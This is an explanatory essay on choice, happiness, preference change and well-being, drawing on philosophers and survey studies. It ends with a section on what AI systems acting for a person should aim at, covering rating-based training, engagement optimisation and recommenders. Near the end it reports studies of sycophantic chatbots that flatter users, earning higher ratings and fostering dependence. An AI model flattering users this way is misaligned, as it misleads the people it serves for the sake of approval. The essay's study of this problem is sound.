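Paul argues that to choose rationally between two outcomes, a person has to give each at least an approximate value. People today generally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. They can't know this before they have one, so they have no rational basis for the value they give it. They therefore can't rationally choose on this basis either to have a child or to stay childless. She doesn't think either choice is wrong, and she accepts that people can choose on other grounds, as farmers did when they needed more workers.

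One reply is that people can ask parents. Paul answers, correctly, that no description will tell you what Vegemite tastes like, but we can often learn how good or bad an experience is without learning exactly what it is like. Someone who has never had a migraine can still know that it is much worse than an ordinary headache, having seen a friend lie in a dark room all day, unable to speak. In *What's So Great About Experience?*, Kauppinen gives a theoretical reason to think this may be enough. He argues that the only thing that makes an experience good in itself is how pleasant it is or how much it contributes to happiness, so we don't need to know its exact character to estimate its value.

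Paul also considers choosing by statistics. A couple could ignore their own feelings and find out whether parents tend to be better off than they would have been without children. The studies she cites disagree, but many suggest that parents with children at home are, on average, less satisfied with their lives. If the couple accepted this evidence, they would have to remain childless. Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, deciding against having one just because of the averages, and finds this bizarre. But she doubts that Sally can claim to be an exception, because nobody has good evidence about which personal characteristics make people happy as parents.

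Instead of choosing between her feelings and the averages, Sally could start from the averages and adjust them a little for what she knows about herself, such as how she copes without sleep. Her estimate would be rough, but Paul accepts rough estimates in other decisions. Kauppinen adds that people greatly overestimate how much major events will affect their happiness. He thinks most people will probably be about equally happy in the long run with or without a child, so Sally can give more weight to other things that are good for her, such as a relationship she wants to develop or work she cares about. The statistician Andrew Gelman has also disagreed with Paul since 2013, and he repeated in *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) that people can decide rationally whether to have a child.

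These replies deal fairly well with Sally's ignorance of what it is like to be a parent, but not with the change in her preferences. If nine out of ten parents tell her they are glad they had children, all nine are saying so after parenthood has changed them.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often choose something because they expect to be glad of it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and rightly took this as a reason to work.

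She then imagines parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. Doctors offer a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech and learn to speak, though he would never hear as well as most people. Without the implant he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult. His deafness will have shaped his character and friendships, and deaf culture will have given him experiences that have no equivalent in the hearing world. His parents will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone very different. The parents conclude that if they refuse the implant, they will be glad they did, and so they should refuse it.

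Harman accepts that their gladness would be reasonable. She rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you can tell that you will reasonably prefer something later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging, you should prefer it now. The same principle is plausible for beliefs because they are always judged by whether they are true, and a well-informed future self is a good guide to what is true. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change depending on whom we love. In twenty years, Stevie's parents will love a particular deaf man and prefer that he be as he is. They don't love him in that way yet, so they can't use that love as a reason now.

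A less controversial example is a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. She would love the child and be glad that it existed, but she should still wait, and if she did, she would later be just as glad to have a different child. People also should not always choose the option they would be gladder to have chosen. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. The mother would be more intensely glad to have the fifth child than to have been prudent, because love is a stronger feeling than prudence.

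Harman seems right that his parents' later gladness can't decide Stevie's case. If they choose the implant, they will come to love a young man shaped by hearing, and they will be glad of that choice too.

Separately, she thinks that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, because deafness limits a person's life in important ways and its benefits don't make up for this. Many deaf people reject this claim. She concludes that the parents should choose the implant.

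Deaf advocates who oppose implants for babies value the lives they have, including their language and communities, and don't see deafness mainly as a lack of hearing. To them, the effort to remove deafness from children looks like a judgement that people like them are inferior. In the documentary *Sound and Fury*, which Harman discusses in a note, a man tells his mother, "I didn't know you didn't accept deafness until now."

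The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that when disabled people prefer their own lives, we shouldn't assume they do so only because they can't have a different one. According to Begon, Barnes objects to Nussbaum's theory because a theory that treats disability as the absence of a basic good will have to dismiss anyone who says they are flourishing without that good. Begon agrees that dismissing disabled people's preferences for this reason would be insulting, but she doesn't think Nussbaum's approach has to do so in general.

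Harman replies to deaf advocates that we can value deaf people as they are and still choose differently for a baby. But she thinks parents shouldn't change a child's race or sexual orientation to spare the child prejudice, even if they could, and she admits that it is hard to say why deafness is different. She suggests that prejudice causes only some of the burdens of deafness. She adds, though, that some of the others persist because society pays too little attention to what deaf people need, which is a reason to change society.

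Harman's argument about gladness applies to hearing people too. They are glad that they can hear, but this doesn't show that hearing is better. Deaf adults can also describe what their lives contain and what they find difficult, and this is useful evidence however glad they are. Stevie's parents need this kind of evidence to compare the two lives, and Harman's brief remarks about the limits of deafness aren't enough to settle the comparison.

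Some predictions of gladness are still useful under her argument. She would have been glad of her evening's work because it was the better way to spend the evening, which was also why she should do it. Ruth can ask herself what she would be glad about after ten years abroad. If it would be the working wells, they are a reason she can already weigh. She should give much less weight to being glad about a husband she had met there, because she might have met a man she loved at home.

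Regret can mislead people in the same way. If 80% of the people who buy a certain car regret it, the car probably has a fault that you would mind too. But Howard's *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret* discusses lymphoma patients who chose a gruelling course of chemotherapy with a stem cell transplant because they thought the only alternative was death. Afterwards, a significant number said they wouldn't consent to it again. Howard argues that their regret can be justified even if they made no mistake, because the treatment taught them something they couldn't have known beforehand and may have changed what they cared about. She still thinks it is worth asking whether you will regret a choice like this, because asking makes you consider how your values might change.

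### Giving every self a vote

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that a person should take account of all the values they have had and will have. He had spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew he valued time with his friends, but he had seen other people come to value time with their children more. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he treats himself as a collective of different selves who make up one person.

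One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than deciding things for herself. The conservation job gives her some freedom and would suit her as she is. Police work would frustrate her now, but if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now.

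On Pettigrew's proposal, the value of each option is a weighted average:

value = (past weight × past score) + (present weight × present score) + (future weight × future score)

The weights add up to 1. The future score for each job comes from the person Aneri would be if she took it. The table gives made-up scores out of 10.

| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri five years ago | 2 | 5 |
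| Aneri now | 3 | 7 |
| Aneri in the future, in that job | 8 | 7 |
| Average with weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 | 5.4 | 6.8 |
| Average with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.0 |

She should choose conservation under the first set of weights and join the police under the second. If her past self has no weight, she should join the police only when her future self has more than 80% of the weight.

The method can also allow for uncertainty. Suppose there is a 70% chance that police work would change Aneri's values, and that otherwise she would keep scoring it 3. With the first set of weights, the job is worth 5.4 if she changes and 2.9 if she doesn't, so its expected value is 0.7 × 5.4 + 0.3 × 2.9, or about 4.7.

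Averaging is better than letting one self decide everything. It explains why Aneri should not ignore her future self, who will have to do the job, or give up everything she now cares about because she could learn to do without it. But the average makes sense only if her different selves use the same scale. If the 8 she would give police work as an officer represents no more than what she would now call a 5, police work scores only 4.8 with the second set of weights, and conservation again ranks higher.

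A more serious objection is that the weights determine the result and Aneri has no neutral way to choose them. If she uses her present values to choose them, her present self has more influence than its assigned weight. If she later joined the police, she might choose different weights, and she would have the same problem. Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to how to set the weights, including what we owe to our past selves, whether we may discount the distant future, and whether selves closer to us should count for more.

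Some choices of weights also give a high score to the life of Sen's contented man. Suppose he scored a life like his at 1 before his hardships began and scores it at 9 now. If his earlier self gets 10% of the weight and his later self 90%, the life is worth 8.2. We could reduce the later self's weight because poverty and propaganda shaped his values, but that would rely on a view about which changes in a person are for the better, which an average of his preferences can't provide. Ruth might reasonably give a lot of weight to the woman she would become by spending ten years repairing wells, and much less to one who had simply stopped expecting company.

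## What people choose when happiness conflicts with other aims

Ruth expects to feel better if she stays, but she may go abroad anyway. That would be a choice-happiness reversal, in which someone picks one option while predicting that the other would make them happier. Economists look for such reversals because many of them use happiness surveys to estimate what people want. The surveys would be a good guide if people almost always chose what they thought would make them happiest.

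### How often choices depart from predicted happiness

In a 2012 study, Benjamin and colleagues put hypothetical choices to 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a national telephone survey and 633 students at Cornell University. Each person faced between one and ten of the 13 choices. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. The researchers asked separately which option people thought would make them happier and which they thought they would choose.

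The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and the disagreements mostly went in one direction. In Denver, 12% of respondents expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1% expected to be happier with the money but would take the sleep. Careless answers alone would tend to produce both kinds of disagreement about equally often. The table shows some of the students' answers, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

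| Students would choose | While expecting to be happier with | Share | Share with the opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boring internship that helps them get a job | A fascinating one that doesn't | 35% | 3% |
| The $140,000 job with less sleep | The $80,000 job with more sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A highly selective college in a small country town | A less selective one with a great social scene | 22% | 3% |
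| Staying up late with friends | Going to bed | 17% | 6% |
| A free slice of orange | A free slice of apple | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit choice as a check, because little except enjoyment is at stake in it, and people rarely chose the option they thought would make them less happy. But in all seven choices where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more often when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

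The internships were the study's one test of interest against career, but taking the boring one may mean just a single dull summer. Half of these students predicted their happiness with life as a whole, and the other half predicted how happy they would be in the few minutes after choosing. Someone in the second group could expect the boring internship to make them gloomy at first but happier in the long run, because it led to a better job. So some of the 35% may have given up happiness now for happiness later. Across all ten student choices, though, both versions of the question produced the same rate of reversals, 22%.

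A more serious doubt is that people who answer both questions may think they are supposed to give different answers. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked some people only one of the two. The average gap between the share who chose an option and the share who expected to be happier with it was then 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, reports that the gap changed direction in three of the ten student choices. The internship was almost certainly one of them, judging by the size of its original gap. The 35% is therefore weak evidence that students put their careers before their happiness, even though the study as a whole found systematic gaps.

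The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was easily the best single guide to their choices. It accounted for 38% of the variation, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. In the internship choice, however, adding them raised it from 24% to 37%. After happiness, a sense of purpose had the most weight, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. Ruth's reasons for going abroad would fit this pattern, since she expects the work to give her a strong sense of purpose.

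Whether someone reverses also depends on how much happiness they would give up by choosing the other option. Some of the Denver patients imagined being a painter who could either earn $40,000 a year and become famous after death, or earn more and be forgotten. When the second option paid $42,000, 3% gave conflicting answers. At $80,000, 17% did. In all, 24% gave conflicting answers for at least one of the four salaries, so a person who shows no conflict at one salary may show it at another.

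Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know why people think Americans are better off than they used to be, even though average happiness has hardly changed. In a pilot question, they asked 209 students to compare being born in 1950 with being born in 1990. Most students chose 1990 (87%) and expected to be happier born then (79%). But 9% chose 1990 while expecting to be happier born in 1950, and only 1% did the reverse. This suggests some people see progress in things other than their own happiness. However, most of the students were born around 1990, so choosing 1950 may have felt like giving up their own friends and lives.

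### What people would want themselves to choose

Some reversals might be failures of self-control. A student may know that she would be happier going to bed but that she would stay up anyway. To find such cases, Benjamin and colleagues asked many respondents a third question about the same two options: "which would you want yourself to choose?" In 28% of cases, the answer differed from what people thought they would choose. In the same surveys, choices differed from predicted happiness less often, about 15% of the time in Denver and 22% at Cornell.

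The third question resembles Jeffrey's question about which preference a smoker would prefer to have, but people could have understood it in several ways. Mina, who watched television instead of revising, might say she would want herself to study because she thinks studying is better. Someone else might name the generous option because they would like to be more generous, and another person might name whatever they wouldn't feel ashamed of. The third question is closer to evaluative judgement than the other two, but it doesn't ask for a considered view or for reasons.

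The 28% also doesn't show how often people wanted to make the happier choice. To check whether self-control explained their main results, Benjamin and colleagues left out every case in which people's predicted choice differed from the one they wanted to make. A sense of purpose still helped to explain what people chose, and both its weight and that of happiness increased. So weakness of will may account for some reversals, such as staying up late, but probably not for most.

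### Happiness against health, money and work

Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017), in *Would you choose to be happy?*, set happiness against one other thing at a time, whereas job offers and internships differ in many ways at once. About 13,000 people in Britain and the United States chose between short descriptions of two lives. For example, in one life you are satisfied but don't have enough money to get by, and in the other you have enough money but are not satisfied. Other pairs replaced money with physical health, family, career success or education. They also described happiness in three ways, as life satisfaction, as daily mood and as feeling that one's activities are worthwhile. This made fifteen pairs, and each person saw five.

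| Happiness against | British respondents who chose the happier life |
|---|---|
| Career success | 71–82% |
| Education | 62–72% |
| Family | 59–69% |
| Income | 57–67% |
| Physical health | 29–43% |

The ranges cover the three descriptions of happiness. People were most willing to choose happiness when it meant a good daily mood and least willing when it meant worthwhile activities. This is a little surprising, given how much purpose mattered to the Cornell students. But their options also differed in happiness, whereas here purpose was one of the descriptions of happiness.

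The preference for happiness over a career need not contradict the internship result, because these lives differed in happiness throughout, while the students were giving up the pleasures of one summer. Few people would accept lifelong dissatisfaction for a promotion, even if many might accept a dull month. The percentages therefore apply to the amounts of happiness and success in the descriptions, and we can't infer from them which of the two people value more in general.

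Each respondent answered two questions about every pair: which life they would choose and which life is better. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to comparing choice with evaluative judgement. In LSE Business Review's *Would you choose to be happy?*, Paul Dolan reports that the results for the two questions differed little. Conflicts like Ruth's could still be common, because opposite conflicts cancel out in the totals. If 14 people out of 100 chose the happier life but judged the healthier one better, and another 14 did the reverse, the totals for the two questions would be identical even though 28 people had given conflicting answers. Imagining a life on a questionnaire also involves little temptation, so people like Mina have no reason to choose against their judgement.

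Health was the exception to the preference for happiness, so Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) studied it further in *Better the devil you know*. They asked 2,005 people in Britain and 2,003 in the United States to choose between a happier life and a healthier one, and told them both lives would be equally long so that nobody would choose health just to live longer. About half the answers favoured the happier life. The respondent's own physical health was the best predictor of the choice, with people in worse health more likely to choose happiness. Happier people were also more likely to choose the happier life for themselves, but their happiness made no significant difference when they chose for a friend.

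One explanation is that people undervalue a good they have little experience of. A cheerful man with a bad back knows he can be happy despite the pain, while a healthy man may be unable to imagine it. Another explanation is that people who care more about happiness have arranged their lives to get more of it. The survey can't separate these explanations, because it measured people's happiness and their choices at the same time.

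Some people may choose health over happiness because they don't know how well people adapt to illness or disability. To test this, the researchers had a random half of the respondents read that many people with chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. Reading this made them more likely to choose the happier life, but it affected their choices much less than their own health did. So ignorance about adaptation explains part of the preference for health. The rest may come from other mistakes, or people may want to be healthy for reasons besides happiness.

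### Small improvements in 126 aspects of life

In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied 126 aspects of life, from sleep to trust in the courts, selected from a list of more than 2,000. American respondents recruited online rated how their own lives had gone on each aspect over the past year, from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes to two aspects, starting from their own ratings. The main estimates use 574,282 choices by 896 people.

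Suppose a mother can have either a 2-point improvement in her children's health or a 6-point improvement in her life satisfaction, with everything else unchanged. The method assumes that she picks the option for which

value of one point × number of points

is larger. If she picks her children's health, one point of it must be worth more than three points of life satisfaction to her. With enough choices of this kind, and some allowance for inconsistent answers, the researchers could estimate the value of a point of each aspect.

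Aspects related to family, financial security and health ranked highest. Among parents, a point of their children's health was worth about 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. A point of life satisfaction or happiness was worth only about twice as much as the average. Social status and feeling generous ranked near the bottom. In the abstract of a later revision, Benjamin and colleagues summarize their respondents' priorities as family, money and health, not necessarily in that order.

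Differences between the studies may explain why the 2012 study found happiness to be the best predictor of choice. Few of its Cornell students would have had children, and the eleven other aspects of life it covered did not include financial security. It also measured how closely predicted happiness matched people's choices, so a mother who chose better health for her children would count as choosing happiness if she expected it to make her happier, even if she was thinking only of them. The newer method is meant to separate her happiness from her children's health by changing one while everything else in her life stays the same.

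That instruction is hard to follow, however, because few parents can imagine their child recovering from an illness without becoming happier themselves. If some respondents counted this extra happiness as part of the recovery, the estimate overstates how much they value their children's health apart from their own happiness.

People may also mean different things by a point on the rating scale. When Benjamin and colleagues measured improvements relative to how much people's ratings typically vary, the order of the 126 aspects hardly changed, so this problem seems less serious. They also asked which wishes people would play down to avoid looking bad, and the answers explained about 15% of the differences between aspects. This might be because respondents tried to make a good impression, or because they really want what society approves of.

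The estimates apply only to changes of up to eight points, and they depend on what people already have. A person who is fairly satisfied with life may prefer a small increase in her savings to more satisfaction, but she might give up all her savings to escape despair. So happiness can be one of the most important things in her life even if she places a low value on the next point of it.

### When people choose out of guilt

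All these surveys treat a choice as evidence of what someone wants. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that choices can be misleading evidence if people care how it feels to choose. They use an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which Norma must divide money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about keeping it all, so she shares it equally. But she would be delighted if someone else made the decision and gave her everything. The table gives made-up values for each outcome, with 5 subtracted for guilt.

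| | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Norma gets everything | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| They share equally | 6 | 6 |

An economist who saw only Norma's choice would conclude that she wants an equal division. Letting her choose whether to hand the decision to someone else would not correct this mistake. If she handed it to someone she knew would give her everything, she would feel responsible for that too, so she would rather keep the decision and share.

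Bernheim and colleagues tested their argument in an online experiment with 2,740 participants. In some tasks participants divided money themselves, and in others a computer divided it. Participants reported how they expected to feel about each outcome, including how guilty, proud or financially satisfied. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, and then estimated the value of the same division when participants chose it and when they did not.

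By this measure, participants were better off with a given division if the computer had chosen it, and the difference was greater for unequal divisions. Their choices therefore overstated how much they would have liked someone else to impose an equal division. Reports of happiness and satisfaction were not enough either, because they ranked some combinations of feelings differently from the estimated preferences.

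Ruth may be a little like Norma. If the employers withdrew the post and she felt only relief, that would be some evidence that guilt had been pushing her towards it. But people can feel guilty about an option because they think it is wrong. If Norma thinks it would be unfair to keep all the money, her choice to share it reflects her judgement, while her wish for someone to give her all of it reflects only what she wants. Bernheim and colleagues call that wish her true preference. This is reasonable if the question is what she would most enjoy receiving, but not if it is which division she thinks is better.

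Their method also counts outcomes only through the feelings they produce. It would give no weight to Ruth's wells working for another thirty years after she stopped hearing about them, although that may be one of her main reasons for going. People who would refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want contact with reality would have the same complaint.

### Are the reversals mistakes?

The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his co-authors found similar conflicts between choice and predicted feeling, and interpreted them as errors. They think people making decisions give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to things that look like solid reasons, such as the size of a salary. They call this tendency "lay rationalism".

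One scenario in the 2012 study fits this theory well. It offers a choice between earning $105,000 at a company where people at your level average $120,000 and earning $100,000 at one where they average $85,000. Of the Cornell students who expected a difference in happiness, 14% would take the higher salary while expecting to be happier with the lower one, and only 2% said the reverse. Taking an extra $5,000 is easy to defend, but it is hard to see why the money would be worth having if it made your life less happy and you had no particular use for it. The same theory could explain why participants in the study generally leaned towards money.

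Benjamin and colleagues connect this reading with Daniel Kahneman's work on experienced utility. His cold-water experiment is a good example of a real mistake, since people hardly ever chose the longer trial once they could compare descriptions of the two. Kahneman later "gave up on happiness", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

The reversals in the surveys follow a different pattern. People who answered both questions could have noticed the conflict, yet the gaps in their answers were larger than when separate groups answered. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the Cornell students about any reversals they might have made, only 7% said they were a mistake. Many of the students said they had been balancing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or brief happiness against long-term goals. Putting your sister's happiness before your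 own is an error only if your own happiness is all that should matter to you.

Hsee could reply that people under the influence of lay rationalism won't recognise it, and that 23% of the students did expect to regret their reversals. The first point is fair, but if no answer people give could count against it, the theory needs other support. The second is weaker than it looks, because a woman who misses a party to look after her sick brother may regret missing it and still think she was right. "Mistake" may also have been the wrong word to use, since some students probably took it to mean ticking the wrong box.

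It seems best to judge each kind of reversal separately. If someone takes the higher salary only because it is higher, and changes their mind once they think about what the money is for, Hsee is probably right about them. Reversals based on purpose or other people's welfare are harder to dismiss, because people can give reasons for them that they still hold after being told about the loss of happiness.

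Nobody in these surveys had to live with the option they picked. Someone who says they would turn down $60,000 for more sleep might accept it if the offer were real. Imagined choices do have an advantage, since temptation, pressure from others and bargaining within a family can distort real ones. Respondents may also have wanted to look good, but Benjamin and colleagues point out that this would probably have led them to choose less money, when in fact they chose more. Respondents' predictions of happiness can also be wrong. If a student is mistaken about the exciting internship, the boring one could turn out to be the happier choice.

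Even perfect data about real choices would not show which ranking is right. They could show that people don't pursue only their own happiness, how much of it they give up and for what, and whether they would choose the same with better information. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure can accept all these results and conclude that people often choose worse lives for themselves. Dolan and his co-authors ran the same survey but disagree about what people should pursue. Dolan is inclined to think people ought not to care about anything that doesn't contribute to their happiness, while his co-authors think people should be free to pursue other goals.

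A subjectivist thinks Ruth's own attitudes help determine what is good for her, so her considered answers would matter a great deal, and the fact that most strangers would choose differently would be irrelevant. A follower of Mill might give the majority more authority, but only a majority of people who had tried both options. None of these surveys selected people who had lived both the lives they compared, and Adler and colleagues found that their respondents tended to favour the kind of life they already knew.

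## What an AI system acting for a person should aim at

Ruth badly wants to stay one evening and asks an AI assistant to write an email turning down the post abroad. She has discussed the choice with it for weeks, and on several mornings she told it that she had gone through the reasons again and still thought the life abroad was the better one. The assistant could write the email without comment, congratulate her on her decision, or remind her of what she said on those mornings. Each response is best by some standard, so the assistant's training will favour one standard over others, whether or not its developers intend this.

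### The best answer to one request

| Standard | Best response to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Momentary preference | Write the email, with no comment |
| Immediate satisfaction with the answer | Write it and tell her she has made a wise decision |
| Felt happiness | Write it, if her forecasts about the two lives are right |
| Life satisfaction | Suggest waiting, if she would be more satisfied with her life abroad |
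| Evaluative judgement | Mention what she concluded on those mornings and ask whether she has changed her mind |
| Informed judgement | Help her find out how long the programme's wells last before she decides |

Well-being has no row because the best response, like the ranking of Ruth's two lives, depends on the theory.

Most requests don't raise this problem. If Ruth wants to convert gallons to litres, every standard favours the same answer. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that users' immediate preferences are a reasonable target for coding, summarising and looking things up. They think this target fails when people ask about relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, because the answer a person wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best.

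In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel listed six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would ideally have, their interests, and values. Unlike the table, this list separates instructions from intentions. Ruth instructs the AI to write an email, but she may only intend to stop thinking about the post for one night. If so, an unsent draft would serve her better than a sent email, even judged by what she wants this evening.

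### What each signal measures

Developers can't observe Ruth's well-being or her considered judgement, so they train systems on signals they can collect. The easiest to collect is engagement, meaning what people click on and how long they stay, which is evidence of momentary preference. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

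Chatbot developers rely more on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare responses to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A separate "preference model" learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to write responses that score well. These ratings mostly measure satisfaction at the end of a reply. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, but hearing it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. A rating of any single reply will not show that effect.

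To measure life satisfaction or regret, developers would have to ask people again days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues suggest doing this with users who agree to it, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Follow-up answers take longer to collect, and many users won't reply. The advice may also have already changed the people who do.

Developers could also ask people what they want to want, but *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns that replacing behaviour with stated preferences is not a solution. People often know which option they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. The paper recommends combining self-reports with other evidence, such as what people search for and how quickly they respond.

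Systems that learn from choices also need an assumption about how choices relate to what people value. A common one is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is the option's expected value to the person, and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. With β at 0, they choose at random. With β at 1 and a difference of one point in value, they choose the better of two options about 73% of the time. Suppose Mina, who watched television when she judged that she should study, does this on 73 evenings out of 100. The formula implies that television is worth one point more to her than studying. It treats the other 27 evenings as random error, and has no room for someone who regularly chooses what she judges to be worse.

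Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a general version of this criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people depart from their best option systematically, not just randomly. A system could try to learn a person's biases along with their preferences, but behaviour alone doesn't show which is which. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out the absurd theory that people are trying to get what they want least.

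Besides training on behaviour and ratings, companies write documents describing how a model should behave, which OpenAI calls a model specification and Anthropic calls a constitution. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that training often includes data generated from such documents, but that human feedback still plays a central role. A company can write any standard into a document, including what users would endorse on reflection, but it still needs a way to tell whether a particular answer meets that standard.

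### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Time spent on a platform can be a poor measure of benefit, because people sometimes stay longer without getting more out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how the measure can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest hoped he would take it away.

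In their model, a person has a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. While the thoughtful side is interested, each item, such as a video, is worth v to it on average. Each item also means giving up whatever the person would otherwise be doing, which is worth W. After each item, the thoughtful side stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of making the impulsive side want another, and then the person goes on to the next one whatever the thoughtful side wants.

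The thoughtful side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person views another p/(1 − p) items on average, losing W each time. This gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away. The table uses the made-up values v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit to the user |
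|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

The platform can measure how many items people view but not how much they benefit. If it treats longer visits as a sign of happier users, it will make its content more and more gripping until people view 10 items and gain nothing. If it goes one step further, they will leave for good. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any starting values, if only p changes, the most engaging content leaves the user with no benefit.

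Engagement can also rise for good reasons. If the platform raised q to 0.875 by offering things people stay interested in, without hooking them, they would again view 8 items, but the benefit would be 8 instead of 2. The platform can't tell from the length of visits which change it has made.

More gripping content may also be better. Suppose v rises from 2 to 2.4 as p goes from 0 to 1/2, and to 2.6 when p reaches 3/4. The benefit then rises from 5 to 6 and falls back to 5, while the number of items keeps rising. So a platform that removed everything gripping would make its users worse off too.

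The model equates what benefits the person with what their thoughtful side judges to be beneficial. This is a reasonable assumption about someone scrolling at two in the morning, but it is less safe for someone like Emily, whose impulse to leave her chemistry course was wiser than her plan to finish it. A system built on the model would have tried to help her resist her restlessness.

### Recommending what people would like to want

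Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared a recommender of each kind in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles. They used the answers to train models that predicted both preferences from a person's reactions to other articles. They then gave 6,488 new participants one recommendation each, based on predicted actual preference, predicted ideal preference, or chance. The ideal-preference recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the actual-preference one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

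Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one, but all then read the recommended article. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. The figures below the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
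| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The standards conflict here much as they do for Ruth. People enjoyed one kind of article more but thought the other had done them more good. A company would choose the actual version if it counted clicks, but the ideal version if it asked people whether they felt better off.

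The study is weaker evidence that the ideal version made people better off. Participants answered right after reading, so we don't know whether the finance tips helped them a month later. Someone who thinks respectable people read about pensions may say both that they would ideally read such an article and that it did them good, even if it didn't. People were more willing to use the ideal service again, but by less than a fifth of a point, which may not persuade a company to give up so many clicks.

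Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied Twitter's engagement ranking. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

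Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to what users say they want. That is fair for political tweets, but for tweets in general the ranking roughly matched what users said they wanted.

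The researchers then ranked the same twenty or so tweets a third way, starting with the ones each person said they wanted. This ranking contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but nearly all the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. So a system that gives people what they say they want can still give them a one-sided view of politics, and some of the harm falls on other people. The result might differ with a larger pool, since the engagement ranking had picked about half of these tweets.

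### Flattery and dependence

Unlike a list of articles, a chatbot can please people by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality than those of a chatbot that didn't flatter them, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A company that trained its chatbot on either rating would make it flatter people more.

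*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, because approval can do harm in such cases.

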